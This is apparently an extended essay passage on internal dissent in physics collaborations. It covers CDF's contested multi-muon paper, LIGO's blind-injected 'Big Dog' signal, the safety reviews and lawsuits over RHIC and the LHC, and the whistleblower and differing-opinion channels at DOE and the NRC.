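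The error's large size also helped. A fault of 5 nanoseconds would have been smaller than the stated uncertainty, so probably nobody would have spent a year looking for it.

### CDF's "ghost" muons

CDF's dispute in 2008 divided a much larger share of the collaboration. Its detector recorded collisions between protons and antiprotons inside a beam pipe with a radius of 1.5 centimetres. *Study of multi-muon events produced in pp̄ collisions at √s=1.96 TeV* (Aaltonen, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) described a large set of collisions in which at least one muon seemed to start outside the pipe. Known particles could explain some of these "ghost" events, but CDF was "presently unable to fully account for" their number and properties. The unexplained events might have come from an undiscovered particle that travelled a short way before decaying, or from detector behaviour that CDF did not fully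 understand.

Almost a third of CDF's 600 or so members, including entire university groups, left their names off the paper. Physics World's *Fermilab ‘ghosts’ hint at new particles* (2008) reports some of their reasons. Peter Renton said Oxford's group wanted CDF to finish its independent studies of ordinary explanations before drawing any conclusion. Mark Lancaster of University College London, who had also removed his name, called the effect very interesting and said the paper was meant to let others check it, but he described the analysis as "a work in progress". Paolo Giromini, who led the analysis, replied that his group had done every check it could think of.

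The paper did not claim a discovery, and both sides wanted more checks. They disagreed mainly about whether CDF should publish before completing them.

Some members may have been especially cautious because of Giromini's earlier work. His group had reported other anomalies in CDF data, including a bump in the masses of muon pairs and an excess of unusual particle jets. Neither appeared in later data. A CDF member wrote in Science 2.0's *Another anomaly bites the dust* that some colleagues had objected when the group asked to rejoin the experiment in 2003. Past failed anomalies are a fair reason to ask for extra checks, but they can't show that a new one is wrong.

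Giromini's group showed the paper to the collaboration in July, and before its release at the end of October, internal reviewers made the authors remove some of their wording about what the events might mean. CDF did not stop Giromini and six others from then posting their interpretation in a separate paper, which proposed three new particles.

The *European Physical Journal C* could not settle the dispute either. In 2010 it published CDF's paper with *Comments and Reply on: “Study of multi-muon events”* (2010), which contained an editor's criticisms and CDF's answer. The journal said it sometimes did this when authors and referees could not agree about a paper of exceptional interest.

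### What became of the signal

The neighbouring DØ experiment looked for similar events in its own data. *Search for Excess Dimuon Production in the Radial Region* (Williams, 2009) reported 712 events with a muon that started between 1.6 and about 10 centimetres from the collision. The uncertainties were 462 and 942, so the result was consistent with zero.

The theorists Bornhauser and Drees (2010) suggested looking at older data too. In *Hunting for CDF Multi–Muon “Ghost” Events at Collider and Fixed–Target Experiments*, they calculated that a simple new particle that could reproduce CDF's muon pairs should also have produced many ghost events in three earlier Fermilab experiments.

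CDF improved its estimate of how many muons came from ordinary particles decaying in flight, but about 54,000 (±14,000) events remained unexplained. About 12,000 events had three or more muons. Aaltonen, Álvarez González and colleagues (2011), in *An additional study of multi-muon events produced in pp̄ collisions*, then tested whether CDF had mistaken too many other particles for muons in ordinary collisions. If so, the angles between the two main muons should have matched those in ordinary collisions. They did not, which counts against that explanation, though not against every kind of detector error.

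The CDF member who writes for Science 2.0 still favoured a mundane explanation, that other particles had punched through the shielding and reached the muon chambers. He later wrote there, in *The multimuon analysis*, that neither DØ nor independent analyses ever confirmed the signal, and that physicists eventually attributed it to CDF's imperfect understanding of its muon detector.

The members who thought publication premature seem to have been right, since no new particle has turned up. But as with CDF's later measurement of the W boson mass, nobody has identified a specific fault that explains the whole result. Publishing also helped by prompting DØ to look for the same signal.

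### LIGO's planted signal

LIGO in the United States and Virgo in Italy search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space from events such as colliding black holes. By 2010 nobody had detected one directly, and the physicists wanted to know whether they would recognise a real wave and handle the discovery properly. According to LIGO, they agreed that a few members could secretly add one or more false signals to the data, or none. Those members would record what they had done in a sealed envelope, which nobody would open until the search was finished.

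On 16 September 2010, scientists on duty noticed a strong signal with the rising pitch expected from two objects spiralling together. They called it the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major. A LIGO member recalls in Nautilus' *The cosmologists who faked it* that the team spent six months checking the equipment and the data, and that the signal passed every test. According to the main search, noise would produce a coincidence this strong about once in 7,000 years. In a different search, which did not assume a particular signal shape, the signal was too weak to count as a detection.

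The sociologist Harry Collins followed the collaboration's arguments from the inside for his book *Gravity's Ghost and Big Dog* (2013). One long argument was about how to estimate the noise. Analysts shift one detector's data in time and count its matches with another detector's data, which must then be accidental. But the Big Dog's own trace in one detector sometimes matched random noise in the other. Members called these matches "little dogs". Some wanted to leave them out because they came from the signal and not from noise. Others replied that leaving them out assumed the signal was real, which was the question they were trying to settle.

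The collaborations approved a paper announcing the discovery. Shortly afterwards, at a meeting in California in March 2011, their leaders opened the envelope and revealed that the signal was fake, as Fairhurst's *The Big Dog “GW event”!* recounts. The people who planted it had mistakenly used old software that reversed the signal in one detector's data.

The team followed its own rules from the first alert to the final paper. Because everyone knew the signal might be false, members who doubted it risked little and were unlikely to seem disloyal. But the exercise was a better test of whether the team was too cautious than of whether it was too credulous. The fake imitated a real wave, so approving the paper was the correct response. To test credulity, the organisers would have had to plant something that looked like a wave at first but that careful checks could expose as a fault. Collins's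 earlier book, *Gravity's Ghost* (2010), describes a planted signal from 2007 that the collaboration noticed but considered too weak to announce.

Because of this practice, many of the scientists who saw LIGO's first real gravitational wave on 14 September 2015 assumed it was another fake. One of them recalls in LIGO's *New Territory* concluding that the blind injection team must have run a test without telling anybody. LIGO's physicists then had to rule out a "rogue" injection by somebody acting without permission. They did this by reconstructing the detector's control signals, as a LIGO technical report explains, and the extra work made the discovery harder to dispute.

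### Does a single paper hide the argument?

Critics of consensus publication argue that it hides minority views. A paper with hundreds of names gives one conclusion without showing whether the collaboration was nearly unanimous or bitterly divided. When CDF's muon paper appeared, the blog post *Discovery of a New Particle?* described it as "signed off on by the entire collaboration", then added that members could drop their names and that somebody should perhaps check the list. Most readers would not know how many names to expect, and those who compared the list with an earlier one still would not learn whether the missing members doubted the statistics, the detector or the timing of the release.

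The usual reply is that open argument inside the collaboration does the same job as published dissent, only better. Colleagues can examine the raw data and rerun the software, while a journal's referees see only the paper. Colleagues can also make the authors change the paper, as CDF's reviewers did. Publishing every unresolved objection might discourage people from raising tentative ones, or let a small group with a weak case attract as much attention as the rest of the collaboration.

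That reply depends on members checking one another's work. It fits LIGO well, where people argued for months about how to calculate the noise, but it fits OPERA's first paper less well if *Science*'s sources were right that few colleagues had checked Autiero's analysis. Even a thorough internal review is not fully independent, because all the members rely on the same detector.

The *European Physical Journal C* has published a paper with criticism attached, and both were still readable. Collaborations could similarly let members who decline to sign a paper add a short statement of their reasons. In CDF's case, other physicists would have learned more from a page listing the studies the Oxford group was waiting for than from the group's missing names.

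## How did accelerator laboratories answer fears of a catastrophe?

Two physicists lost their positions over OPERA's mistake, but it endangered nobody. Accelerator laboratories have also had to answer people who feared that an experiment might destroy the Earth. Los Alamos had dealt in secret with its worry about igniting the atmosphere, whereas the debate over accelerators took place in public before the machines started.

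In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who asked whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) might create a black hole. RHIC was a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, that would smash gold nuclei together. The physicist Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize, replied that a black hole was not credible but that the collisions might conceivably produce strangelets, a hypothetical form of matter, though he thought a disaster implausible. The press took up the story, and Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger (Johnson, *The Black Hole Case*, 2009).

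### The feared events and the cosmic-ray argument

Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. Some theorists think that matter containing a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable. A strangelet would be a tiny lump of this matter. If it had a negative charge, it would attract ordinary nuclei, convert them into strange matter and keep growing until it had turned the Earth into a dense ball about a hundred metres across.

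Vacuum decay would be worse. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough disturbance might shift a small region into a lower one. The change would spread through the universe at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The third fear was that a collision would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the matter around it. According to Einstein's theory, gravity between colliding particles is far too weak to make one. Collisions could make one only if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger over very short distances.

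Physicists' main reassurance was that such collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars, some with far more energy than any accelerator can supply. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated that about 3 × 10²² cosmic rays energetic enough to match a collision in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the proton collider at CERN, have struck the Earth since it formed. The LHC's two largest detectors each expected about 10¹⁷ collisions, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of roughly 100,000 LHC programmes.

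A difference in speed weakens the comparison with cosmic rays. A cosmic ray hits stationary matter, so anything it creates keeps moving fast, whereas two collider beams meet head-on and their products can be almost at rest. A fast-moving dangerous object might break up or pass straight through the Earth, but a slow one might stay and grow.

### The Brookhaven review

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, dealt with two of the fears quickly. Gravity in RHIC's collisions would be at most about 10⁻²² times as strong as the nuclear force. About 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions had happened close enough for their effects to have reached us, and none had caused vacuum decay. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, which put the risk of vacuum decay below 2 × 10¹¹/10⁴⁷, or 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

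Strangelets were harder, because nobody can calculate the properties of strange matter reliably. The reviewers listed four conditions for a disaster:

1. Strange matter is stable in bulk.
2. Very small lumps of it last long enough to matter.
3. A collision of heavy nuclei can make such a lump.
4. The lump's most stable form has a negative charge.

The reviewers thought each of these unlikely. They also pointed to the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it. Iron nuclei from space have hit iron nuclei on its surface about 10²⁸ times without converting the Moon into strange matter. But to apply this to RHIC, the reviewers had to make assumptions about how fast a strangelet would be moving and whether iron nuclei behave like gold nuclei. On their most pessimistic assumptions, the Moon's survival ruled out only a risk above about one in 10,000.

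In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, the CERN theorists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) tried to avoid the problem of speed by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, which sometimes leaves the products nearly at rest. Any strangelets would drift into newly forming stars and make them explode, and astronomers see too few such explosions for this to be common. From this they calculated that the risk was at most 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million, over RHIC's ten years. Jaffe and colleagues noted a loophole in this argument, since a strangelet might decay before it reached a star but still last long enough on Earth to do harm.

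Both teams then misdescribed their own numbers, as Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, pointed out to them. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. At a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per ten-year period, running it that long would mean a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that the one-in-10,000 limit left "a comfortable margin of error".

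After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven reviewers refined the calculation, which lowered that limit to one in 100,000. They also withdrew the reassuring words and declined to decide what risk was acceptable. They said they relied mainly on theory anyway. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) thought that position might be defensible but complained that Brookhaven had publicised a different argument. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still sent readers to the uncorrected version of the paper.

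### How small must the risk be?

Kent accepted that the true risk was small and might well be zero. Dar's team had calculated an upper limit, and no evidence suggested that the real risk was close to it. But a laboratory that relies on the limit alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were that large. With 6 billion people alive, a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ means 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that multiplying the two numbers was "absurd". Kent replied that this was elementary risk analysis, and that most people would pay extra to avoid a single enormous loss.

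To find a better threshold, Kent looked at British rules for nuclear waste. In effect they did not tolerate more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. Spreading the same expected harm over the world's population gives:

(10⁻⁶ × 5) / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

The limit from Dar's team, 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, was about two million times higher. Counting future generations makes the standard even stricter. If the population stayed at 10 billion for the next billion years and each person lived for a century, the Earth's destruction would end or prevent 10¹⁷ lives, and the threshold would fall to about 10⁻²².

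Some people at Brookhaven and CERN preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly 10⁻⁹ per year. Kent objected that we don't let an industry kill 10,000 bystanders a year just because far more people die of natural causes. A stronger argument is that the benefits of research might justify some risk. Kent partly agreed, but said the laboratories had argued that the risk was negligible, not that it was worth taking.

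His thresholds seem reasonable, but the cosmic-ray evidence on strangelets could not meet them. Anyone who adopts them has to rely on theory, and so has to ask how likely the theory is to be wrong.

### Black holes that pass through the Earth

According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's argument that accelerators could not make black holes. In 2001, physicists including Steven Giddings calculated that the LHC might make a black hole every second if space has extra dimensions.

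CERN appointed a panel, which reported in 2003 that any black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would be harmless because they would evaporate almost instantly. This process, called Hawking radiation, is widely accepted, but nobody has observed it. In 2004 William Unruh, whose earlier work had helped establish the theory, co-wrote a paper that called it an open question whether real black holes emit Hawking radiation. Unruh later told the *New York Times* that critics of the LHC had missed the point, since physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

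Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, examined what would happen if black holes made at the LHC did not evaporate. Michelangelo Mangano worked at CERN. They found that the usual cosmic-ray argument still held for black holes with an electric charge, because electrical drag would stop them inside the Earth or the Sun, and both have survived. But a neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass through both, so their survival does not show that a slow one made at the LHC would be safe. No known theory allows a black hole to lose its charge without also evaporating, but Giddings and Mangano did not think current knowledge strictly ruled it out.

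They closed the gap in two steps. Both depend on the distance below which extra dimensions would make gravity stronger than usual.

- **If the distance is less than about 200 ångströms** (20 billionths of a metre), a black hole inside the Earth would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to become dangerous, even if it grew as fast as possible.
- **If it is more than about 15 ångströms**, cosmic rays would have made black holes that got stuck in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser than the Sun. Even at the slowest possible growth, these would have destroyed stars that astronomers know to be over a billion years old.

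The two ranges overlap, so every case falls under at least one of the arguments. The second argument depends on observations of a few suitable stars. Johnson counts eight white dwarfs, and the data on five of them come from a single paper.

CERN's own review used this work, and the claims grew stronger at each stage. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ellis and colleagues wrote of "no conceivable danger", and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee called their work "proof". Johnson is right to criticise this, but he overstates his case when he says that CERN had abandoned evaporation as a safety argument by 2008. Ellis and colleagues still expected any black hole to evaporate before it reached the detector's walls, and they explained openly why cosmic rays and colliders differ in speed. They used the evidence from stars as a second argument, in case black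 holes did not evaporate.

Physicists have since started this kind of work earlier. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) presents a similar analysis for a proposed collider, still unbuilt, that would be about seven times as powerful as the LHC.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised a more general problem. When experts calculate the chance of a disaster, they give the chance on the assumption that their argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

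P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it is flawed. Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that the report has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand.

1. The sound case contributes 0.000000001 × 0.999, or just under one in a billion.
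2. The flawed case contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.
3. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report.

A smaller figure in the report would hardly reduce the total estimated risk. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. With that figure and the same two guesses about flaws, the total would still be one in a million.

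The one in a billion is only an illustration, and the other two inputs are guesses. There is some evidence about how often arguments are flawed. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, and by one statistical estimate the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. But medical papers may be a poor guide to physics, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Nobody has comparable evidence for the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed. If that risk were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk would be only about two in a billion.

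A very low figure is plausible, because most mistakes in a safety argument have no effect on whether the Earth is in danger. For example, after RHIC had run for about five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that our planet's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, since nobody would be here to observe it if it had been destroyed. They corrected this flaw, which experts had missed, and put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the old limit.

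But serious errors do happen in well-understood physics. In 1954 designers at Los Alamos modeled the Castle Bravo bomb without the reactions of one form of lithium. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for using several arguments, because a disaster would require all of them to fail. They still thought the LHC needed more study. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of a disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had yet justified so low a figure.

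Jaffe's team wrote that no limit on the risk is possible if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics, and Dar's team said that somebody can always invent a hypothesis to defeat a safety argument. Taken seriously enough, such doubts would forbid dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answered that nobody has suggested how a dropped pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as risky. Colliders fall between a dropped pencil and a known danger, because people have described how they could cause a catastrophe but no evidence shows that any of these mechanisms is real.

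### Reviewers who wanted the machine

Johnson, a law professor, was less concerned with the equations than with who checked them. CERN described its 2003 panel as independent, although one of its six members worked there. Four of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 review were at CERN, and an early version listed the fifth as being there too. Giddings worked in California, but CERN had already approved him for a visiting post. Nearly 9,000 physicists took part in CERN's experiments, and the laboratory boasted that half the world's particle physicists came there for research. It would have been hard to find many qualified reviewers with nothing to lose from a delay.

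Johnson also thinks physicists learned to stick together after losing the Superconducting Super Collider, a larger machine in Texas that Congress cancelled in 1993 after spending $2 billion. Many physicists lost their jobs, and some blamed the cancellation partly on divisions among scientists.

These ties are a good reason to want outside reviewers, but weak evidence of a cover-up. Deliberate concealment is unlikely, because a physicist who hid a real danger would have been risking their own life and their family's. That risk doesn't prevent wishful thinking or careless arithmetic, and the Brookhaven episode involved at least some careless arithmetic. Ord and colleagues proposed adding a red team to such reviews, as the Drell panel had for nuclear weapons. Johnson wanted a judge to hear evidence from both sides and took no position on whether the LHC should run.

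### Replies to the outsiders, and the lawsuits

The loudest warnings came from people outside particle physics. Otto Rössler, a German chaos theorist, calculated that a black hole from the LHC might destroy the Earth in little more than five years. CERN's reviewers did not cite him, but the laboratory asked Hermann Nicolai, an expert on gravity at a Max Planck institute, to respond, and he found the argument invalid and inconsistent. The LHC came close to its full design energy in 2015, so Rössler's shortest estimate has also proved wrong.

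In August 2008, the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga made a more careful case, arguing that Giddings and Mangano had not ruled out all risk and proposing that the LHC's energy be raised gradually. Part of his case used a model of black holes by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms. Giddings and Mangano replied within 19 days that he had applied a formula inconsistently, which he denied. Casadio and Harms then co-wrote a paper arguing that there was no danger, which is a strong answer because the model was theirs. Plaga also argued that unusually small black holes might pass through white dwarfs. As of late 2009, Johnson had found no reply to this argument from Giddings and Mangano.

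Not all the replies were scientific. John Ellis, an author of CERN's review, called opponents "nuts" in a talk to colleagues that August. He said the best answer was to get the LHC working, because then everybody would know the review had been right. But a working LHC would not have proved that, because in the slower scenarios a black hole would grow unnoticed for hundreds of thousands of years or more. A few weeks later, a faulty electrical connection released helium into the tunnel and tore part of the machine from the floor, delaying the first collisions until late 2009.

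Opponents of the LHC also went to court:

- **Switzerland:** A court dismissed a case in 2008 because CERN has legal immunity there.
- **European Court of Human Rights:** The court refused an emergency order in a short email that gave no reasons.
- **Germany:** A plaintiff tried to make the government use its membership of CERN to stop full-power operation. The case reached the Constitutional Court, which rejected it in 2010.
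- **United States:** Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the Department of Energy in Hawaii for an environmental study. Judge Helen Gillmor ruled that American funding for the LHC did not give her jurisdiction, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010.

None of these courts held a trial on whether the LHC was safe. Gillmor wrote that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists", but she thought it belonged in politics.

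### Did any insider object?

Johnson found nobody within particle physics who said openly that the LHC might be unsafe, but physicists did raise doubts about the safety arguments. Unruh's paper weakened CERN's case for evaporation, and Giddings and Mangano pointed out the gap in the cosmic-ray argument themselves. Kent criticised the reasoning of both the Brookhaven and CERN teams while receiving financial support from CERN. There is no sign that any of them suffered for it.

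Francesco Calogero, a theoretical physicist in Rome who had led the Pugwash disarmament conferences, came closest to complaining about silence. In 2000 he wrote that many colleagues he had spoken to privately about RHIC seemed more worried about public relations than about presenting the facts objectively. He thanked several people for their help without naming them, apparently to avoid linking them to his views. But Calogero was concerned about strangelets, and he thought simple calculations were enough to dismiss the fear of black holes at RHIC.

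The lack of open dissent may mean that physicists agreed the LHC was safe, or that they were afraid to speak. Agreement seems more likely for most of them, since theorists with secure university posts published awkward results about black holes and still considered the LHC safe. It is harder to judge what younger physicists thought, because any who kept quiet to protect their access to LHC data would have left no record of their doubts.

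## Do dissent channels and whistleblower laws protect laboratory staff?

Most laboratory staff lack the secure university posts held by the theorists who published awkward results about black holes. When Roy Woodruff filed his grievance at Livermore, it went to the university that ran the laboratory. Staff at American nuclear sites now have several formal channels. Some deal with whether a technical warning is right, and others with whether an employer punished the person who gave it, so a critic may need two at once.

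| Channel | What it examines | Who decides | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 708 complaint | Retaliation by a DOE contractor | DOE officials | Job back, back pay, legal costs |
| Differing professional opinion | A technical or policy disagreement | A senior manager at the agency | A changed decision or further work |
| Inspector general | Wrongdoing, including retaliation | Investigators report and managers act | Findings and recommendations |
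| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Safety at nuclear weapons sites | DOE, after the board's advice | Safety changes, if DOE agrees |

### How a retaliation complaint works

Part 708 is the federal rule for employees of the contractors that run Department of Energy (DOE) sites. Under DOE's *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (2019), employees are protected if they report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger, a substantial violation of law, or gross mismanagement. They must report it to their employer, a higher-tier contractor, DOE, Congress or another official who oversees the site. The rule doesn't protect disclosures to journalists. Employees can also refuse dangerous work, but only after asking the employer to remove the danger.

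A complaint then goes through five steps:

1. The employee files a signed complaint within 90 days of learning of the retaliation, usually with the head of the DOE field office that oversees the contract. The employer gets a copy, so the employee can't stay anonymous.
2. The head of the field office can dismiss the complaint, for example because it is late or plainly has no merit. The employee has 10 days to appeal.
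3. If the complaint survives, DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals appoints an investigator, who normally has 60 days to report.
4. An administrative judge from the same office hears witnesses under oath and decides the case.
5. Either side can appeal to the office's director. After that, the energy secretary can change the result only in extraordinary circumstances.

The burden of proof favours the employee. The employee must show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. The contractor must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway. If this rule had covered Arthur Tamplin in 1970, Livermore would have had to show convincingly that he would have lost eleven of his twelve staff even if he had never criticised nuclear power. Evidence that every laboratory was cutting its budget would not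 have been enough by itself.

A judge who finds retaliation can order the contractor to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages and legal costs. The rule doesn't mention punitive damages. Employees who lose their case recover none of their legal costs, which is a serious risk for someone who has just lost a salary.

The process is also slow. If every stage takes its full allotted time, the first decision comes 265 days after the complaint (15 + 15 + 25 + 60 + 90 + 60), not counting the wait for a hearing transcript. An appeal can add another 110 days. If DOE misses its deadlines, that does not entitle the employee to have the decision overturned.

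DOE employees make every decision in this process, even though DOE pays the contractor and may have wanted the project that the contractor's employee criticised. Contractor employees can instead complain to the Department of Labor under the Energy Reorganization Act, but they generally can't pursue both routes over the same facts.

Part 708 also excludes complaints based on facts in which the employee improperly disclosed classified information. That exclusion is reasonable in principle, but it makes an employee's protection depend heavily on what counts as classified, which the government also decides.

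### Will Part 708 survive?

Part 708, the Department of Energy's whistleblower rule, was still in force in July 2026. *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), which the department issued that May, would have ended Part 708 and many other regulations one year after 13 July 2026 unless the department extended them. The department gave its rules on access to classified information five years instead of one, because it considered them necessary to protect its staff, sites and secrets.

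DOE had called the change non-controversial but withdrew the rule on 9 July after receiving objections. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), an identical proposal was still pending, with no date for a decision. If the protection had an expiry date, it would lapse on that date unless officials acted. The Labor Department route rests on an act of Congress, so DOE could not end it this way.

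### Differing professional opinions

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects staff who have an objection to talk to their supervisors first. If that fails while a document is still in draft, they can refuse to concur with it and get a written response. Once the agency has settled its position, they can file a differing professional opinion, which is a formal written objection to that position.

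Under the directive the NRC (2023) adopted that July, managers consult the objector and set up a panel of employees who know the subject. The panel reports to an office director or regional administrator, who decides and must explain the decision. The NRC aims to finish within 135 business days, or about six months. The objector can then appeal to the agency's top staff official or, in some cases, the commissioners. The NRC aims to resolve appeals within another 77 business days.

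This process meets two of Helen Longino's conditions fairly well, because it gives critics a recognised venue and requires a manager to answer the argument. It does less for equality, since a senior manager can reject the panel's conclusions. It also offers no compensation, so an objector who suffers for filing has to make a separate complaint, for example to the inspector general.

The Department of Energy's *Differing Professional Opinions for Technical Issues* (2011) covers technical concerns about the environment, safety and health, and requires employees to try routine channels first. NNSA's *SD G 442.2, Differing Professional Opinions (DPO) Process* lets the Under Secretary for Nuclear Security, who also runs the nuclear weapons programme, choose who makes the final decision in each case. The objector therefore has less assurance of an independent judge than the Drell panel's Red Teams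 would have provided.

### Inspectors general and the safety board

An inspector general works inside an agency, investigates fraud, waste and misconduct, and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. Inspectors general can get documents that an employee can't, but they mostly have to persuade managers to act on what they find. The Department of Energy's inspector general also has a whistleblower protection coordinator, who tells staff about their rights.

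The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board comes closer to being an independent check on technical safety. Congress created it in 1988 to review DOE's nuclear weapons sites, and it has its own engineers and inspectors. It advises DOE and can't order changes, but the energy secretary must respond publicly to its formal recommendations.

By 2026 the board was barely able to do this. It should have five members and needs three for a quorum, which it lost in January 2025. Acting chairman Thomas Summers left that October, making Patricia Lee the only member (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). Members could once stay on until a successor arrived, but Congress has restricted this in most cases, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum, the board would be able to offer only nonbinding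 advice, not formal recommendations.

The board's staff can still inspect sites, but they need access. In a letter to Congress in summer 2026, the board's chair complained that officials had denied it unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities and operational databases, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026), an article about the Nevada nuclear site. Campaigners quoted in *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (nuclear-news, 2026) described similar restrictions at Los Alamos, which was increasing its production of plutonium bomb cores. The board could have done much less to help a laboratory employee who brought it a warning in 2026 than one who did so in 2011.

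### What happened to people who used the channels?

The Government Accountability Office's *Department of Energy* (2016) reviewed how DOE protected contractors' employees. It found that independent reviews of the contractors used sound methods and revealed problems with how freely staff could raise concerns. Many contractors also assessed themselves, often with poor methods, and overstated their openness. Some of their surveys had response rates of about 5 percent.

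A survey like that is nearly useless. If 50 of 1,000 employees answer and 45 say they feel free to speak, the contractor can report a figure of 90 percent. But the other 950 might all disagree or all agree, so the true figure could be anywhere from 4.5 to 99.5 percent. Frightened employees also have a good reason not to fill in their employer's survey.

The auditors also found that DOE had issued only two violation notices to contractors for retaliation in 20 years. The independent reviews make it hard to believe that retaliation was that rare. The Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say* quotes the auditors' finding that DOE had not clearly defined what would count as evidence of a "chilled work environment", one where staff are afraid to speak. Without a clear definition, DOE probably missed violations.

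Employees struggled with the procedure too. FEDweek describes a case from the review in which DOE dismissed a complaint as too vague. When the employee supplied more detail, DOE dismissed it again, saying the employee was now recharacterising the events.

DOE has changed some of its rules since then. Milano (2017) reported that DOE had clarified its power to fine contractors that retaliate against people who report nuclear safety concerns. DOE also revised Part 708 in 2019. Hanford Challenge (2016), a group that supports whistleblowers at the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, thought DOE could not reform itself and wanted Congress to add punitive damages and direct access to jury trials.

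The NRC has better data because it has repeatedly surveyed its own staff. Its study of reprisals, released in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found that the share of employees who thought it was safe to speak up at the NRC rose from 45 percent in 1998 to 77 percent in 2015, but had not changed significantly since 2009. In 2015 about 15 percent said they would not use the formal dissent processes, and 82 percent of that group cited fear of negative consequences.

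People who had actually used the processes were much less positive. Government Executive (2014) reported a survey of staff who had filed formal objections:

- About 75 percent reported poor performance reviews afterwards.
- 63 percent felt excluded from work activities.
- 25 percent thought they had missed promotions because of it.
- 25 percent reported verbal abuse from supervisors or colleagues.
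- Only 32 percent thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

These are the objectors' own reports. A 2010 inspector general's audit checked some of the claims and confirmed that several people had received lower ratings right after they objected, but it could not establish that the objections were the reason. Staff also tend to file only after informal talks have failed, so filers probably already had worse relations with their managers than other staff did.

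The evidence on differing professional opinions comes from very few people. The NRC (2014) said it was pleased with the feedback from its survey of filers, but it surveyed only the 12 who were still at the agency, so it missed anyone who had left because of how managers treated them. The NRC blacked out the percentages in its later study to protect the filers' anonymity, but Dave Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, published them from a leaked copy in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018). He calculated that nine people had probably answered the first survey. In the second, in 2016, 100 percent of respondents reported negative consequences, but he acknowledged that there may have been only one respondent.

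Lochbaum concluded that the whole agency had a chilled work environment, but the NRC's study found that the data did not establish this. The NRC defines a chilled environment as one where several people believe that speaking up will bring reprisal, and Lochbaum's conclusion fits that definition better. The data can't show how often reprisals happened. The agency's critics and supporters do agree that the process needs improvement, since it was one of four subjects at a 2025 workshop of former commissioners, managers and staff described in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025).

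### Walter Tamosaitis and the mixing tanks

Hanford made plutonium for weapons and now stores about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks. DOE hired Bechtel to build a plant that would turn the waste into glass. Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer with the subcontractor URS, managed the plant's research and technology group.

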